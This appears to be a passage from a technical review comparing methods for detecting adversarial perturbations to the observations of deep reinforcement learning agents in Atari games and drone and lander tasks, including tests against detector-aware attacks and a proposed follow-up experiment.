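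In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues reimplemented visual foresight and tested it against attacks that add the same pattern of changes to every observation. An attacker can compute such a pattern before the game and add it in 0.027 milliseconds. The table gives a *Pong* agent's average score over ten games at an ε of 0.01. Scores run from −21 to 21, and the agent scores 21 without an attack.

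| Pattern of changes | No defence | Visual foresight |
|---|---|---|
| New for every observation (fast gradient sign method) | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| New for every game, from the gradients of its opening steps | −20.0 | −19.7 |
| Fixed in advance, from averaged gradients | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Fixed in advance, from a step-by-step search | −21.0 | 0.7 |
| Same search, with identical changes to all four frames | −19.8 | 0.4 |

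Visual foresight fully protected the agent from the attack that Lin's team had also used, but failed completely against two others. Lin and colleagues had thought a prediction network was unlikely to reproduce a pattern designed to fool a different network. A pattern that never changes may be an exception, because it looks like part of the background and the network may copy it into the predicted frame. Tekgul and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not account for the order of the results, since the pattern that is identical in all four frames did less damage than two of the others.

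They also compared the attacks with random noise, a comparison that is missing for the drone and the lander. Noise of the same size did not significantly lower the scores of agents playing *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Freeway*, so in these games the harm comes from the direction in which the attacker changes the input.

### Measuring the curvature around an observation

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, need neither a second network nor earlier frames. They measure how the policy's loss bends in the neighbourhood of the received observation s₀. The loss is

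J(s) = −log π(s, a*)

where a* is the action that the policy prefers at s₀ and π(s, a*) is the probability it gives to that action at a nearby observation s. The loss is small if the policy is nearly certain of its choice. The detector takes a small step η from s₀, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, and compares the true loss there with the loss that the gradient predicts:

L = J(s₀ + η) − ( J(s₀) + ∇J(s₀) · η )

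L is zero if the loss is a straight line along the step, and negative if the loss bends downwards and so rises less than predicted.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen expect strongly negative values at normal observations and values closer to zero or positive at manipulated ones. An attacker searches the images close to one frame for a point where the policy prefers a wrong action. If the search ends at a local minimum, the loss cannot bend sharply downwards there in any direction, since otherwise the attacker could have moved further and lowered it more. Training, by contrast, adjusts the network's weights over all the states the agent visits, which does not limit how sharply the loss bends around a single normal frame.

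Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove a version of this argument. Suppose the attacker minimises the loss for the wrong action plus a penalty for moving away from the original image, and the penalty's curvature is never more than c. Then at a local minimum the curvature of the loss is at least −c in every direction. As they acknowledge, real attacks do not always reach a local minimum, so the proof gives a reason to expect the difference but does not guarantee it.

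In an example with invented numbers, the policy gives its preferred action a probability of 0.9, so the loss is 0.105. The loss predicted from the gradient after the step is 0.305. At a normal observation the actual loss after the step is 0.155, so L is −0.15. At a manipulated observation it is 0.295, so L is −0.01. Over a run without attacks, L has a mean of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.03. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the detector raises an alarm whenever L is above −0.06 or below −0.24, so it flags the manipulated observation.

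Each decision requires one gradient calculation and two runs of the policy, one of which the agent needs anyway to choose its action. The detector checks the curvature in only one direction because computing the full curvature for 28,224 inputs would require a table of about 800 million entries. It needs about as much computation as DeepSHAP with a single stored observation, whereas the drone's pixel detector used 30. It still needs more than the drone's hidden-layer detector, which does not work back through the image layers. At the drone's speed of about 0.05 seconds per run, the extra run and gradient would probably take 0.1 seconds or more, compared with 0.02 seconds for the 48 SHAP values and the LSTM. The formula also requires a list of action probabilities, so the drone and the lander, whose outputs are continuous, would need a different loss.

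Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested six attacks on agents for seven games: *River Raid*, *Road Runner*, *Alien*, *Seaquest*, *Boxing*, *Pong* and *Robotank*. They set the threshold so that the detector raised a false alarm on 1% of normal observations. The table gives the share of manipulated observations it caught. The average over the games is included for comparison with an earlier method from image classification, which measures how the relative probabilities of the outputs shift under random noise.

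| Attack | Curvature, range over games | Curvature, average | Noise method, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.4–100% | 99.8% | 62% |
| Iterative, with momentum | 91.0–100% | 98% | 68% |
| Iterative, with Nesterov momentum | 86.5–100% | 96% | 71% |
| DeepFool | 86.0–99.6% | 93% | 43% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 71.3–98.8% | 86% | 4% |
| Elastic net | 68.7–94.3% | 80% | 10% |

The last two attacks search for the smallest input change that alters the action, and both methods detect them least often. The drone and lander detectors were trained and tested only on variants of the fast gradient sign method, the easiest attack in this table to detect.

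A false alarm rate of 1% is also still high, because at the speed of Lin's agents, which make 15 decisions a second, the detector would raise a false alarm about every seven seconds. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen describe their study as the first to investigate detection in deep reinforcement learning, but visual foresight is six years older, and they do not compare their method with it.

### Action sequences and stored transitions

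Tekgul and colleagues propose a detector that uses the agent's actions, not the images. An agent tends to follow a given action with the same few actions from one game to the next, and an attack changes this pattern. The detector estimates from 12 normal games how often each action follows any given action, and learns from another 24 how far a single game usually departs from these frequencies. During play, it updates the frequencies for the current game and raises an alarm if they stay too far from the normal ones over a window of steps.

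In *Pong*, the detector identified every attacked game without a false alarm, for three agents and all five attacks. It did worse in *Freeway*, where it missed up to half of the games attacked by one method, because some attacks changed as few as 20% to 30% of the agent's actions. In *Breakout*, its precision for one agent was 0.7 against four of the attacks and only 0.2 against the fifth. Attacked games of *Breakout* can end within 112 steps, before the action counts have settled. Each figure is based on ten games. Tekgul and colleagues chose the settings that scored best for each game and agent, so performance on a new game would probably be lower.

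The detector needs time. It ignores the first 400 steps in *Pong*, but the drone's flight lasts only about 40 steps and the lander's descent perhaps 160. An attack on only five steps, like those that made the drone crash or lose its way, would also barely change the statistics of a long episode. Tekgul and colleagues designed the method for attacks that continue throughout, and for tasks where the agent can avoid a defeat by abandoning the game after an alarm, whereas a lander cannot abandon its descent.

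A detector can also look for unusual transitions, where a transition consists of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation* (Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues, 2022) stores transitions from 500 episodes and estimates how densely they fill the space around any new one. The detector flags a transition if its density is lower than that of every stored transition. A second module then replaces the suspicious state with a weighted average of the next states from similar stored transitions.

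The tasks, which included balancing a pole on a cart and driving a taxi on a grid, were much smaller than Atari games, and the agents used tables instead of neural networks. The alterations were random noise for three of the tasks and a shift of one square for the taxi. With the right data scaling, three of the eight density methods had a balanced accuracy above 90% in all four tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal observations that the detector labels correctly.

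Villanueva and colleagues measured this accuracy while restoring the true state after every alarm. When the system had to rely on its own repairs, some of the best detectors became harmful. A mixture of Gaussian distributions had perfect accuracy on the pole task when the attacks came at random steps, but with its own repairs the agent scored worse than with no defence. The repaired states were slightly wrong, the detector flagged them as further attacks, and the errors accumulated. In tests of the drone and lander detectors, alarms never changed what the agent did, so those tests could not have revealed this problem. Three of the same researchers later presented another detector in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2024).

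### Attackers who know of the detector

A detector tested only against attackers who are unaware of it may do worse against attackers who know how it works. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested this by changing the Carlini and Wagner attack so that it also tried to keep L at a normal level. They discarded settings that reduced the attack's effect on the agent by more than 10%. At the same 1% false alarm rate, the detector caught an average of 63% of manipulated observations, down from 86%, and 38% in *Seaquest*, down from 72%. The attack became less effective as it became harder to detect, which fits their argument that an attacker cannot freely choose the curvature. Another attack of this kind, which imitates the outputs of a normal observation, cut the detection rate of the noise method to under 2% but left the curvature method at 86% or more.

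Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence, and called defending against one who did an open problem. Tekgul and colleagues note that an attacker who knew about their detector could attack less often or only at a few decisive moments, but they tested neither strategy. Villanueva and colleagues avoided neural networks partly because earlier work had found detectors built from them the easiest to fool, and they also tested only attacks that ignored the detector. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022), which covers simulated control tasks, describes attacks aimed at its detector and at the combination of the policy and the network that cleans the observations. There are no such tests for the drone or the lander.

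### Why the detection figures can't be ranked

In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) review research from 2021 to 2025 and list detection as one defence alongside several ways of training more robust agents. They name generalisation, efficiency and scalability as the main challenges. Choosing between detectors is difficult because the published figures measure different things.

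| Detector | Signal | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|
| Visual foresight | Actions for the received and predicted frames | Precision and recall per step, for attacks that changed the action |
| Curvature | Bend of the loss around the observation | Share of manipulated observations caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
| Action sequences | Which action follows which | Precision and recall per game |
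| Transition density | How unusual each transition is | Balanced accuracy per step |
| Drone, hidden layer | 48 SHAP values over ten steps | Accuracy per ten-step sample |
| Lander | 48 SHAP values at one step | Accuracy per step |

Detection rates can differ greatly depending on whether they are measured per step or per game. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 5% of manipulated steps and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal ones, with independent errors. It will almost certainly raise at least one alarm during a 200-step attack, so its detection rate is 5% per step but nearly 100% per game. It will also raise a false alarm in 18% of normal 200-step games.

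Leaving out failed attacks matters almost as much. Suppose 61% of attacks change the agent's decision, as in the drone study, and a detector catches 95% of those and 25% of the rest. Its detection rate is 95% if failed attacks are left out, as Lin does, and 68% over all attacks.

The curvature figures are the most useful of these because they can be converted to accuracy. Catching 86% of manipulated observations at a 1% false alarm rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 92% on an evenly split test. The drone's 90% accuracy cannot be converted the other way, since it could come from many combinations of missed attacks and false alarms. Even after conversion, a comparison would be between different agents, attacks and attack strengths. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two existing detectors caught between 34% and 87% of manipulated Atari frames, depending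 on which attack had produced them.

### Raw activations instead of SHAP values

The closest relative of the SHAP detectors uses the same hidden layer without computing attributions. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes the outputs of the policy's last hidden layer, groups normal observations by the action the agent chose, and fits a Gaussian distribution to each group. The suspicion score of a new observation is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the group for its action:

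d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the list of hidden outputs, μ is the group's average and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how much each output varies and how the outputs vary together. The distance measures a deviation relative to how much that output usually varies. If the outputs are independent, a deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to d² for an output with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.25 for an output with a standard deviation of 1.

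This detector was effective in its designers' tests on Atari games. It also treats random noise and unfamiliar scenes as abnormal, so by design it does not distinguish an attack from an unusual but genuine observation. The result suggests that a detector can work from raw activations alone, but it does not show how well such a detector would work on the drone or the lander.

Neither the drone study nor the lander study reports results for the same detector trained on raw activations, so it is unknown how much SHAP values contribute to the detectors' accuracy. With fixed background data, the 48 hidden outputs and the goal's bearing and distance fully determine the drone's 48 SHAP values. Like the signatures of image classifiers, these SHAP values add no information, but they may make the existing information easier for a detector to use.

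An experiment on the drone could measure how much this helps. It would train the same LSTM on the same flights with three different inputs:

- the 48 SHAP values, as published
- the 50 numbers from which they follow, each rescaled by its mean and standard deviation in normal flights
- the yaw output alone.

The researchers would train each version several times on the same ten-step samples, starting from different random weights. They would then set each detector's threshold on separate normal flights, so that all three had the same false alarm rate, and compare the share of attacks each caught. They would report detection separately for attacks that turn the drone and attacks that don't, and false alarms separately for sharp normal turns and steady flight.

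If a detector worked as well with the raw numbers as with the SHAP values, the SHAP values would be useful for explaining a flight to a person but unnecessary for detection. If it worked as well with the yaw output alone, it would mostly be recognising sudden turns. The SHAP values might improve detection only when training data are scarce, so the experiment should include training sets of several sizes. It could also test the detectors on attacks they had not seen in training, as *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* already does for a driving agent with attacks of increasing strength.

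The test set would have to be larger than in the original study. With 1,000 normal and 1,000 manipulated samples, chance alone typically moves an accuracy of 90% by about 0.7 percentage points, and by more if the samples overlap. A difference of one or two points between detectors would therefore be weak evidence that one is better. The drone would need a false alarm rate of 0.1% to finish most of its flights. Measuring that rate would take at least 10,000 normal samples, which would produce only about ten false alarms.
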